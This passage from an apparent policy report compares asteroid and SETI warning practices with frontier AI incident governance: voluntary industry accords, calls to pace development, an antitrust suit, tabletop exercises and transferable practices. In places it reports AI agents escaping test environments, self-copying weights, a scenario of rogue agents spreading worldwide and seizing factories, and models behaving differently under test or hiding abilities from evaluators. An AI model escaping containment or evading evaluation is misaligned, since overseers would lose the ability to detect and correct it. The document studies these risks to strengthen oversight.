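News of a dangerous ability should therefore reach the board, but none of these controls includes a report to the government or a rival. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and acknowledged that governments may eventually turn the measures into law.

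The Accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms less favourably as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

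The outside audit is the most useful of the promises, though its value depends on what the auditors may see and publish. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month after that, so the companies will choose auditors before they know what standards to apply.

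### Who could act in an emergency

The developer would usually have to act first, because it controls the computers that run its models. The three federal agencies advise developers to build ways to block or shut down agents quickly, and to check that containment works before restarting them. A model is much harder to shut down if it has copied itself elsewhere, so the agencies tell developers to focus particularly on any way an agent could copy its own weights.

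In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), a study for the research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues examined cases in which human oversight fails to restrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. They found no consensus on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or what the best warning signs would be. Detection depended mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, and a model may behave differently during tests. Containment might fail if the AI had gained significant resources before anyone noticed. They also found no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response.

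Governments have since dealt with part of this. Several jurisdictions now have reporting duties, as the RAND study recommended, and the United States has an official definition of a control incident. But there is still no AI equivalent of the 10% impact probability at which governments should start preparing on the ground for an asteroid, since the federal agencies list severity scores for incidents as future work.

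The authorities that receive reports have limited powers to respond. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model that is on the EU market. Such an order would do little about agents that had already escaped onto other people's computers, or about a model that a company uses only internally. SB 53 does not authorise California's Office of Emergency Services to require a technical investigation or even a follow-up report. LawAI wants the office to have the power to compel records and testimony, and to examine the systems involved with outside experts. GovAI notes that the EU does not require an independent investigation either.

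It is also unclear how developers, the businesses that deploy their models and the people who use them would divide the work in an emergency. More than 400 people discussed AI incidents at a federal workshop in May, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying these three groups' responsibilities among the remaining tasks.

Countries have only begun to cooperate. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The AI Act lets European regulators share some of what they learn with their American counterparts. These links might carry an urgent warning between major powers, but unlike UNOOSA's circular, they would not reach every government.

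### The call to slow down

A developer that crosses a threshold could also warn its rivals, and they could all slow down together. In June the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, wrote that the company would expect to slow or pause development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) records the main objections, which were that the companies wanted rules to protect them from competitors, were naive about China, and were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves.

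Anthropic's chief executive made a more detailed proposal on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of progress: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a large group of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group might take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

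1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now argues that researchers can learn a lot from current models, and that even one or two extra years to study them could greatly reduce the risk. This explains what a pause would be for better than most earlier calls for one did. The benefit depends on companies spending the time on safety research rather than on preparing their next products.

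Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was leading the race at the time and preparing to go public. A slowdown that keeps all developers in their current positions suits the leader, even if the leader is sincere. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, calls the move a rare moment of agreement among the major developers but notes that other forces were still pushing them to go faster.

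### The antitrust suit

Six days after Amodei's essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow down. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that their main evidence is that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress gives subscribers less for their money, and that competition makes companies act responsibly. Their lawyer also objects to leaving safety to "private self-serving agreements". The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026),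 to companies asking the government for regulation.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, had already warned that fear of antitrust law might deter even clearly beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety tests. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, examined a joint pause, the legally riskiest form of cooperation. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they normally condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons. A promise by rivals to stop developing and releasing products closely resembles an agreement to limit output.

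The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who then stop work on similar models until the danger has been dealt with. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement for a court to condemn. If they all sign one contract, a court may strike it down automatically. Separate contracts between each company and the same auditor are easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still halt another's product. Felstead observes that notification, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause effective but would also prove that an agreement exists.

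Safety may not be an adequate defence to an antitrust claim. An association of engineers once argued before the US Supreme Court that price competition would endanger the public, and the Court rejected this as an attack on the whole purpose of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks courts might treat AI companies more leniently because the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who aren't their customers. But a company that relied on this would face years of litigation, and triple damages if it lost.

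By this analysis, the plaintiffs have a difficult case. Publicly supporting a proposal is not the same as committing to it, and the statements of 12 September set no date, trigger or penalty. Amodei's essay acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. But even a weak suit can discourage the companies from discussing the details they would need to agree on a verifiable pause.

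### Slowing down alone, or by law

Companies have slowed down voluntarily. In late September Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents escaped from another test environment. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

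Hours later, OpenAI published its own appeal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Altman added that the limits could rise as safety measures improve and people's abilities grow. OpenAI's reasoning is that competition drives progress and spreads power, but that people could lose control of their future if AI became too capable too quickly. Landymore mocked the head of a leading AI company for worrying about the speed of AI as if someone else were responsible for it. Anthropic had answered a similar complaint in June by arguing that a company that paused alone would only change who was in the lead. That is a reason not to stop altogether, but a poor excuse for refusing a short delay, as Anthropic's own six-week delay shows.

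A law would avoid the antitrust problem. Felstead argues that if Congress required developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, a company that obeyed could hardly be accused of conspiring with its rivals. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and resident outside evaluators, and would set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own development. Amodei still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In June, Felstead thought Congress was the least likely route in the near term, and the White House has since told the companies to police themselves.

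## What tabletop exercises show and miss

Nobody has yet had to deflect an asteroid on course for Earth, announce a confirmed extraterrestrial signal or regain control of AI agents that have spread around the world. The people who would do these things can only practise, mostly through tabletop exercises, in which officials or experts talk through a fictional crisis in their roles. Planetary defence specialists have run such exercises for more than a decade, and in 2025 they could compare them with a real case.

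### How an exercise is built

NASA's *Planetary Defense Interagency Tabletop Exercise 5 After-Action Report* (2024) describes each step of the fifth exercise in a series run by NASA and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). It took place on 2 and 3 April 2024 at a Johns Hopkins University laboratory in Maryland. The organisers spent about six months preparing. They set four objectives, including exploring what could be done in space with more than ten years' warning, and wrote a scenario that would make participants discuss these objectives. About 95 people attended, some of them online.

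Players receive new information in timed instalments, which organisers call injects. The first was an envelope containing a mock notice from IAWN, the asteroid warning network, of a 72% chance that an asteroid would hit Earth on 12 July 2038, just over 14 years away. Later injects included a list of possible space missions, conflicting news reports and a burst of inaccurate social media posts. After each inject, a facilitator asked the players prepared questions.

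At least four notetakers covered each session, using forms that matched the objectives. Most sessions ended with a hotwash (a quick discussion of lessons while memories were fresh) and a feedback form. The organisers then sorted the notes and feedback into gaps and recommendations for a public after-action report.

### Fourteen years' warning

NASA and FEMA held the earlier exercises in 2013, 2014, 2016 and 2022. In the 2022 scenario, a small asteroid struck North Carolina six months after its discovery, as SpaceNews recounts, and the players included state and local officials. The 2024 exercise gave players much more warning and was the first in the series to include international partners. It was also set at a single moment, so players had to decide what to do without learning the outcome.

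The organisers left the asteroid's size uncertain at that point. It was probably 100 to 320 metres wide, but could have been anything from 60 to 800. Telescopes could not observe it for another seven months because it had moved too close to the Sun. NASA's *Quick-Look Report* (2024) gives an impact a 45% chance of affecting nobody and a 28% chance of affecting more than 100,000 people.

At first many players thought 14 years was plenty of time. They became less sure once they saw how long spacecraft take. A probe that flies past an asteroid typically needs three years from the start of work to launch, and one that stays alongside it needs five. On the second day, senior officials considered three options:

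- wait until November for new telescope observations
- start work on a flyby probe, for $200 million to $400 million
- start work on a probe that would stay with the asteroid, for $800 million to $1 billion.

Participants favoured the two probes but expected Congress to refuse the money until an impact was certain. "Congress will tell us to wait", one wrote. That may well be right, but Congress is not on the list of participating organisations, so they were predicting the decision of people who did not take part.

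The exercise gave firmer evidence of confusion among the players. Some thought that SMPAG, the space agencies' advisory group, would choose the mission, when it can only recommend one. NASA showed them a slide with the agreed thresholds for issuing a warning, preparing on the ground and planning missions ticked off. But players noticed that the thresholds only settle when planning should begin, and that nobody had agreed how to choose between missions. Most of the countries represented had no procedure for passing on an asteroid warning. IAWN deals with warnings and SMPAG with space missions, but no international body had a similar role in preparing on the ground.

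*Tabletop Exercise Illuminates Gaps in Responding to Theoretical Asteroid Threats* (2024) reports that Lindley Johnson, formerly head of NASA's planetary defence office, said the largest gap is that astronomers do not know the whole population of asteroids. The exercise could not reveal this gap, because a scenario that begins with a notice in an envelope assumes that somebody has already found the asteroid.

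The exercise also caused some of the misinformation it was meant to prepare for. The press ran misleading headlines about it, and the website Live Science had to explain that NASA had not warned of a real strike in 2038.

### Which findings led to changes

The 2022 exercise revealed 11 gaps, and two years later NASA listed what had happened to each. The clearest improvements were cheap and within the planetary defence community's control. One team trained more people to run its models of impact damage, and the organisers redesigned their charts because non-specialists had struggled with the old ones. For gaps that were expensive to close, NASA mostly listed workshops and studies. It had not refined its strategy against misinformation. On public awareness, NASA credited both Hollywood films and the success of the DART mission.

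The largest item on the list is the NEO Surveyor space telescope. NASA had been developing it since before the 2022 exercise, so it is poor evidence that the exercise changed a budget. No other item is a comparable spending decision.

Less than a year after the 2024 exercise, the asteroid 2024 YR4 showed which of the gaps mattered.

| Gap found in an exercise | Recorded response | What happened with 2024 YR4 |
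|---|---|---|
| Too few people could run NASA's orbit and damage models (2022) | The damage team trained more staff | JPL's contribution depended on one orbit analyst working from home |
| Weak radar (2022) | A study of needs, and possible upgrades at Green Bank | No radar observed the asteroid |
| No quick way to send a probe (2022 and 2024) | Three workshops and a report | A NASA team leader judged that nobody could get one ready in time |
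| No public statements approved in advance (2024) | A recommendation to write templates | NASA's online posts had to wait for approval |

This is fairly good evidence that the exercises found real weaknesses. Players in 2024 also worried about changes of political leadership, and a new administration took office eight days before NASA sent its first notices. But specialists already knew about many of these problems, and NASA acknowledges that much of its 2024 list repeats earlier strategies and reports. The exercises may have spread that knowledge among officials more than they added to it.

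NASA had promised that the after-action report would come with an improvement plan assigning responsibility for each action. The report has 13 recommendations but no such plan. It links several of them to existing national goals but names no office and sets no deadline for carrying them out. That makes it hard for outsiders to hold anyone responsible when the same gap turns up in the next exercise.

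### A practice asteroid and a real one

SMPAG has been running a longer exercise in three stages, which it calls sprints. In the first, the space agencies worked out how each would organise itself and what tasks a real threat would involve. The second covered coordination among national delegations, and the third covers communication, including with IAWN. Since August 2024 the group has used an invented asteroid, 2024 PDC25, which an international team created for the May 2025 Planetary Defense Conference in South Africa.

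The exercise began with IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 PDC25* (2024), a mock notice dated 1 August that gave a 1.6% chance of impact on 24 April 2041. Delegations met every week and divided the work into six packages, covering missions, spacecraft, costs and communication. The exercise ran in real time, and by early October the probability had risen to 10%. According to Cano, Barbee and colleagues' *Overall Results of the SMPAG Work Package on Mission Scenarios* (2025), the group then recommended that governments start designing a flyby probe, a second probe to stay with the asteroid, and several kinds of deflection mission. It also recommended that they consider redirecting spacecraft already in flight.

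In December the scenario jumped to April 2028. A probe had flown past the asteroid, which was now certain to hit somewhere along a 470 km strip of Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It was about 150 metres wide, but its mass could still be anywhere from 2 to 7 million tonnes. Making it miss the Earth would require moving the impact point 7,370 km north, across densely populated parts of Africa and Europe, or 15,352 km south, mostly across water.

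Because of the asteroid's orbit, ramming it could only push it south. This would take four to seven spacecraft, plus a probe to measure the results. A spacecraft could also push the asteroid with an ion beam, the exhaust from its engine, for months or years. This method would need two or three spacecraft to push it north and four or five to push it south. One spacecraft carrying several nuclear devices could push it in either direction. The group also considered moving the impact point only part of the way south, into the ocean or Antarctica, if studies could show that this would not cause a dangerous tsunami or do too much harm to the ice. It left the choice of direction and method to governments.

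The players could compare these options because the organisers had assumed a cooperative world. Between the two parts of the scenario, governments had accepted the main recommendations, and a flyby probe had been designed and launched in three years. Expensive construction started only after the impact became certain, which fits what American officials expected of Congress. But design work had started when the probability of impact was 10%, and the exercise did not test whether anyone would have paid for it.

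Astronomers discovered 2024 YR4 eleven days after the second mock notice, so SMPAG had both a practice asteroid and a real one on its agenda when it met in Vienna in February. In the exercise, weekly meetings and work on missions had begun as soon as the impact probability was put at 1.6%, with almost 17 years to go. The group decided to wait on the real asteroid, which had a probability of just over 1% with less than eight years to go. The two decisions are not inconsistent, because the real asteroid was smaller and new observations were arriving every few days, but the exercise was a poor guide to what the group would do.

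Borzych drew the same lesson in his review for NASA. In exercises, mission planning has traditionally begun when an asteroid reaches level 1 on the Torino scale, but he found that in practice "this proved premature". Most asteroids soon drop back below that level. He recommended changing the exercises and the guidance behind them to reflect this.

The mismatch comes partly from the way people write scenarios. Most asteroids with a 1.6% chance of impact will miss, so a realistic exercise would usually end with an all-clear and nothing for the mission designers to do. Organisers choose the rare asteroid whose chance of impact keeps rising, because that is the case people need to practise. But players who rehearse only that case get no practice at waiting, or at explaining why they spent money on a threat that disappeared. Organisers could start with several asteroids, each with a 1% chance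 of impact, and let chance decide which, if any, becomes dangerous.

Borzych's evidence is one asteroid that turned out to miss, 2024 YR4, which doesn't show that planners should always wait. Brent Barbee of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center told him that speed would have helped if a similar object had faded from view with an impact probability of 10% or more. A better rule for exercises might depend on when astronomers expect new observations. Waiting does little harm when they will know more next week, but it is much riskier when they are about to lose sight of the asteroid for years.

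According to SMPAG's *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025), the Italian Space Agency was still planning the third sprint in October 2025. A real asteroid had therefore tested communication with IAWN before the exercise reached that stage. The group had learned practical lessons, such as keeping results in a shared folder in a common format and involving its legal coordinator from the start. Funding for that coordinator had run out in August 2024, the month the exercise began, and the chair was still looking for more the following February. SMPAG will update its plan for responding to a credible threat, in draft since 2018, only after the exercise ends. The next conference scenario is due in May 2027 in Montreal.

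### A practice message from Mars

The best-known SETI exercise was an art project, "A Sign in Space", led by the artist Daniela de Paulis. On 24 May 2023 the European Space Agency's Trace Gas Orbiter, which circles Mars, beamed a coded message to Earth. Radio telescopes in West Virginia, California and Italy recorded it. De Paulis's team put the recordings online and invited anyone to work out what the message meant.

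Thousands of people joined an online forum to try to decode the radio signal. Within about ten days, they had extracted an image of scattered white dots. Understanding the image took about a year. In June 2024, an American father and daughter, Ken and Keli Chaffin, found that applying a simple set of rules to the dots turned them into diagrams of five amino acids, which are building blocks of proteins.

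The project tested what might happen after a confirmed detection if astronomers published the data. It suggests that a large, open group of amateurs can decode a difficult message, and that the public might wait much longer for an explanation than for the news. A year is probably an optimistic estimate of that wait, because humans wrote this message for other humans to solve.

The exercise did not test the rules that SETI researchers have needed in practice. Everyone knew when the signal would arrive, where it came from and that it was not alien. Nobody had to rule out interference, deal with a leak or decide when to call another observatory. These were the difficult parts of the false alarms in 1997 and 2020. A future exercise could include them if a few organisers hid an artificial signal in a telescope's data without telling the team. Physicists who search for gravitational waves have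 tested themselves this way.

### AI crises in two hours

RAND designed its AI exercises so that busy officials could join without preparing. Each lasts two hours. The 10 to 16 players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency", which began in spring 2025.

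The scenario has two turns. In the first, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, and their goals are unknown.

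The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could not easily mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so a wrong guess about the attacker in the first turn could have ruined the response in the second.

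All four groups discussed attribution, which isn't surprising because the scenario hid the culprit and players were asked to consider who it was. The finding that the responses were incompatible is more informative, and it led players to look for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

Players also wanted the government to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, find out who made it, and tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Many pointed out that most people with the necessary skills work for AI companies. The players did not settle whether the government should build its own team or arrange to borrow the companies' experts.

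The players had no plan to follow. They wanted to find infected machines and shut them down, but did not know which systems were most vulnerable, whether a coordinated shutdown was possible or how much damage it would do. In the two groups that discussed the public's role, some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would destroy equipment needed for the recovery. One group noticed that the agents had probably compromised the telecommunications network, so officials might have no reliable way to give orders.

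Repeating the scenario let Smith and colleagues separate concerns that came up every time from those that only one group raised. But four similar groups can all overlook the same things. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations, and only the fourth group consisted entirely of current or former officials. Asking players what they wish they had also tends to produce long lists, because they give up nothing by asking for more. RAND plans to give some future players the tools that earlier ones asked for, such as rapid attribution, and see how much they help, which would be a much better test of what is worth buying.

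Players in every run wanted a way to talk to China about a rogue AI. In September 2026 the White House took steps towards a hotline for AI incidents, though there is no evidence that the exercise prompted the move.

A smaller simulation took place in Washington on 8 April 2025, on the sidelines of a technology conference. Players first received ambiguous intelligence that an AI company might have lost control of a system, then signs of foreign interference, and then a report that China might have developed artificial general intelligence. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of this, and doubted that anyone could write one to cover every case. The only detailed public account is the organisers' own report, *Responding to the Unknown* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025), which describes the questions players faced in more detail than their answers.

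The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also held two exercises with technology companies in 2024, on security incidents involving AI systems. It used them to write a guide, published in January 2025, on how companies and the government should share information about such incidents. The guide is voluntary, but it is a more concrete result than a list of gaps.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was milder than anything in these scenarios, and it raised the question of whether it was serious enough to report. RAND's players never had to face that question because their scenario opened with 26 deaths. Designers of AI exercises could learn more about reporting rules by simulating a near miss, in which a company finds something odd in its logs and has to decide whether to tell anyone.

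### Missing rivals and invented odds

Exercises are weakest as evidence of how rivals would treat one another. The possible path of the asteroid in the 2024 exercise crossed Mexico, North Africa and Saudi Arabia, but NASA lists no government agency from any of these places among the participants. One player asked how the United States would feel if a hostile country on the path decided on its own to use a nuclear device, but only Americans and their partners were there to answer.

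RAND's players came from the US government, think tanks and universities. They could agree that cooperation with China was essential without finding out whether China would cooperate. They also did not have to persuade an AI company to shut down a profitable service or show its secrets to a competitor. In the Washington simulation, some people played foreign governments, including China's, so the others at least had to deal with an opponent. But a person playing China at an American conference can only show what they think China would do.

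Even the right people may behave differently in an exercise. NASA describes its own as a "low-stress, no-fault" environment, which encourages officials to admit what they don't know. For the same reason, the exercise reveals little about how they would act with careers, money or lives at stake. Wildfires, holidays and a faulty remote connection to a telescope also complicated the real response to 2024 YR4.

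An exercise cannot show how likely its scenario is. For asteroids this does little harm, because astronomers calculate the odds separately and players know that the scenario's 72% chance of impact is invented. Nobody can calculate the odds of a robot insurgency. RAND chose to explore loss of control because the potential harm is so large, while accepting that how it would happen is unclear. Spending two hours on a vivid scenario can easily make it seem more likely, even though players have seen no evidence that it is. Officials who use exercises to set budgets should get their estimates of likelihood from somewhere else.

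### Does practice improve performance?

Participants usually think tabletop exercises help. NASA reports that 91% of those who completed the feedback form felt better prepared after the 2024 exercise. But the forms averaged only 41 responses each, and people who feel prepared may not perform well.

Research on health emergencies, where exercises are much more common, has the same weakness. A 2017 review by Elena Skryabina and colleagues found that participants generally gained knowledge and confidence, but few studies had checked what happened in a real emergency. She and other colleagues later studied health workers who responded to the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing, and found that those who had taken part in exercises felt better prepared. This is better evidence because the emergency was real, but it still relies on the workers' own judgement, and keen staff may be more likely both to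 volunteer for exercises and to feel ready.

An exercise can correctly identify weaknesses that then go unfixed. In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a British rehearsal for a severe influenza pandemic. The organisers concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were not sufficient to cope, and listed 22 lessons. Fewer than half had been put into practice when COVID-19 arrived more than three years later, partly because the government had moved officials to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

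The American exercise Crimson Contagion, which ran from January to August 2019, simulated a new influenza virus that spread from China and killed 586,000 people in the United States. Federal agencies were unsure who was in charge, and states struggled to get supplies. The same problems appeared in 2020. But the final report is dated January 2020, the month the United States confirmed its first COVID-19 case, so officials had little time to act on it. This makes Crimson Contagion a weaker example of neglect than Cygnus.

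Cygnus was also limited by its assumption that pandemic influenza would spread whatever the government did. Players therefore did not practise mass testing, large-scale contact tracing or lockdowns, which became central to the response in 2020. Carrying out all 22 lessons from the exercise would have left the government better prepared for influenza, but would not have filled this gap.

A South Korean exercise proved more useful. Reuters reported in March 2020 that about two dozen of the country's disease specialists had held a tabletop exercise in December 2019 about a family who returned from China with an unexplained pneumonia. They worked out how to identify an unknown coronavirus and used the method when the first suspected case appeared in January. One of them called the choice of scenario blind luck.

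The timing was luck, but it also helped that the specialists would do the testing themselves and left the exercise with a method they could use at once. Most of the lessons from Cygnus, by contrast, needed money or a decision from somebody else, as do NASA's faster probes and the rapid analysis of AI models that RAND's players wanted.

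## Which practices carry over to AI

The astronomers' practices depend on facts about asteroids and signals that may not be true of AI. The five most important are whether outsiders can observe the event, whether anyone gains from causing it, whether the evidence becomes clearer over time, whether there is a clear moment when the threshold is crossed, and how much warning there is.

### Five conditions

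Anyone with a good telescope can check the position of an asteroid. Others can check a SETI signal only while it lasts, so nobody could observe BLC1 again. Outsiders can test an unreleased AI model only if its developer lets them, because it runs on the developer's computers. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes a "detection asymmetry" in which developers see nearly all the early signs of danger but have the least reason to report them, while the people who could judge the harm do not see them. Governments can change this by demanding access, and developers can change it by granting access, as Anthropic has promised to do.

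Nobody profits from an asteroid impact, but a SETI researcher can become famous by announcing a detection too early. AI developers profit from building the abilities that their thresholds describe, and they can have reasons either to announce those abilities or to withhold them. *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay prompted by OpenAI's release of o3 in 2025, notes that companies have enormous incentives to declare that they have built AGI, partly because investors may have paid for that promise. A finding that a model is dangerous, by contrast, brings delay and expense. Outsiders should therefore be most suspicious when a company claims that it has built AGI or that its model is safe.

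New observations of a large asteroid nearly always settle whether it will hit. Evidence about possible extraterrestrial signals is less reliable, and the International Academy of Astronautics warns that follow-up studies may never give a definite answer. With AI, testers can learn more about a model over time, but the developer may replace it before they finish. METR also has to build new tests as models improve, because most of the tasks it first used to measure AI took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

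An asteroid either hits or misses, whereas AI abilities grow by degrees. The 1% impact probability used for asteroid warnings is only a convention, but anyone can see whether a calculated probability is above it. It can be harder to tell whether AI has crossed a threshold. METR's estimates of the pace of research at Anthropic, for example, ranged from well below the company's threshold to well above it.

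Astronomers had almost eight years' warning of a possible impact by the asteroid 2024 YR4, and a reply to a distant signal could wait for decades. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only four weeks after announcing that the model might be Critical. Short warnings also leave institutions little time to learn. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that nuclear and health agencies developed their routines over decades of practice, and that AI institutions will need theirs before the incidents from which institutions usually learn.

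### Eight practices

| Practice | Condition that AI fails | Does it transfer? | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public numerical thresholds | A clear crossing | With changes | A common minimum, and tests that outsiders can run |
| Independent duplicate assessment | Outside observation | With changes | Access to unreleased models, and more than one kind of evidence |
| Named recipients | None | As it is | None to the list itself |
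| All-clear notices | Evidence that settles | Not at all for a model's abilities | Dated findings that expire |
| Verification before announcement | A long warning | With changes | Apply it to publicity, but not to precautions or private warnings |
| Consultation before an irreversible step | Nobody gains by going ahead | With changes | A short list of steps, a deadline, and a rule for failed talks |
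| Exercises | None | As they are | None that astronomers do not also need |
| Periodic revision | Nobody gains by changing the rules | With changes | Shorter intervals, and approval from outside the developer |

### Thresholds and assessments

A public number works for asteroids because the three centres all measure the same thing, whereas AI developers measure different things. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared three companies' rules on cyberattacks. OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do and Google DeepMind's on how much extra harm it would cause, so a model could cross OpenAI's High threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no threshold for cyberattacks. A company with weaker rules can claim to be as committed to safety as its rivals and still release sooner, which puts pressure on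 those rivals to weaken their own rules.

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum for misuse, based on the extra harm that a model makes likely. For each type of attack, they calculate:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected annual harm is $50 million. If AI doubled both the number of attempts and the success rate, the harm would rise to $200 million, of which $150 million would be due to AI. The total for a model is the sum over all types of attack, adjusted for who can use the model. A model that anyone can download is given more weight than one that only vetted customers can use.

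The formula would make developers' promises comparable, but it needs numbers that nobody has. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of worldwide cybercrime damage that ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and they had to assume many of the other inputs. They found too little evidence to set a number for biological weapons. Their threshold for automated AI research is based on a break in the trend of AI progress rather than on harm, so it is limited by METR's wide margins of error.

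Asteroid specialists avoided this difficulty by choosing a threshold without trying to define where danger begins. IAWN sends a letter when an impact probability passes 1%, so a mistake does little harm. Developers and governments could more easily agree on AI thresholds if the lowest one triggered only a report and used a plain score on a shared test. Outsiders would keep and run the test, and replace it when it became too easy. Expensive safeguards could still depend on fuller evidence.

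Duplicate assessment helps only if the assessors can make different mistakes. The asteroid centres all rely on the same observations. AI evaluators have a similar weakness if they all judge a model by its behaviour in tests, because a model that hides its abilities could mislead them all. At least one evaluator should also use other evidence, such as internal records or interviews with staff, as METR did at Anthropic. Evaluators should agree beforehand on what counts as crossing a threshold, or they may reach opposite conclusions about the same model, as two Chinese laboratories did.

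### Warnings and all-clears

A list of named recipients is the easiest practice to copy because it depends on none of the five conditions. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a US clearinghouse to collect evidence of AI abilities that could be dangerous or useful for defence, and to pass the important reports to people who could act on them.

Reports of some events should go to the recipients automatically. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues would treat three AI events the same way: a model helping someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model. Waiting for proof of harm makes little sense in these cases. For example, a developer may notice that someone has stolen its weights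 but cannot see what the thief does with them.

IAWN could issue an all-clear for 2024 YR4 because nothing was likely to change the asteroid's orbit. An AI model, however, may gain new abilities a month after its test if somebody finds better tools or instructions for it. A finding that a model is below a threshold should therefore carry a date and expire, perhaps after six months or whenever the developer gives the model new tools. An all-clear still makes sense for an incident once the developer has found and stopped every agent involved. Developers should also announce when they withdraw a precautionary rating, as SETI researchers should for a failed candidate, because people will otherwise find it hard to tell caution from real danger.

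The SETI rule of checking before announcing suits claims a company wants to make, such as that it has built AGI. A developer that believes it has done so should ask others to confirm it first, and the public loses little by waiting. The rule is unsuitable for dangers, because a developer that waited for certainty could leave a dangerous model poorly guarded for weeks. OpenAI, for example, tightened its security while still unsure about GPT-6 Astra. Developers should take precautions and privately warn officials at the first serious suspicion, then publish their conclusions after the checks.

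### Consultation, exercises and revision

SETI researchers can wait for everyone's views before replying to a distant signal, but an AI developer that waits may lose customers to a rival that does not. A general duty to consult would therefore probably break down. A narrower duty might last if it covered only the publication of a model's weights and perhaps a few other steps, such as letting AI take over the development of its successors. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but nobody can recall the copies once a company has published the weights. The duty to consult would need a deadline and a rule for what happens if the talks fail, and the SETI declaration provides neither.

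Organisations could also do much of the consulting before a crisis. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel would choose the crisis scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside.

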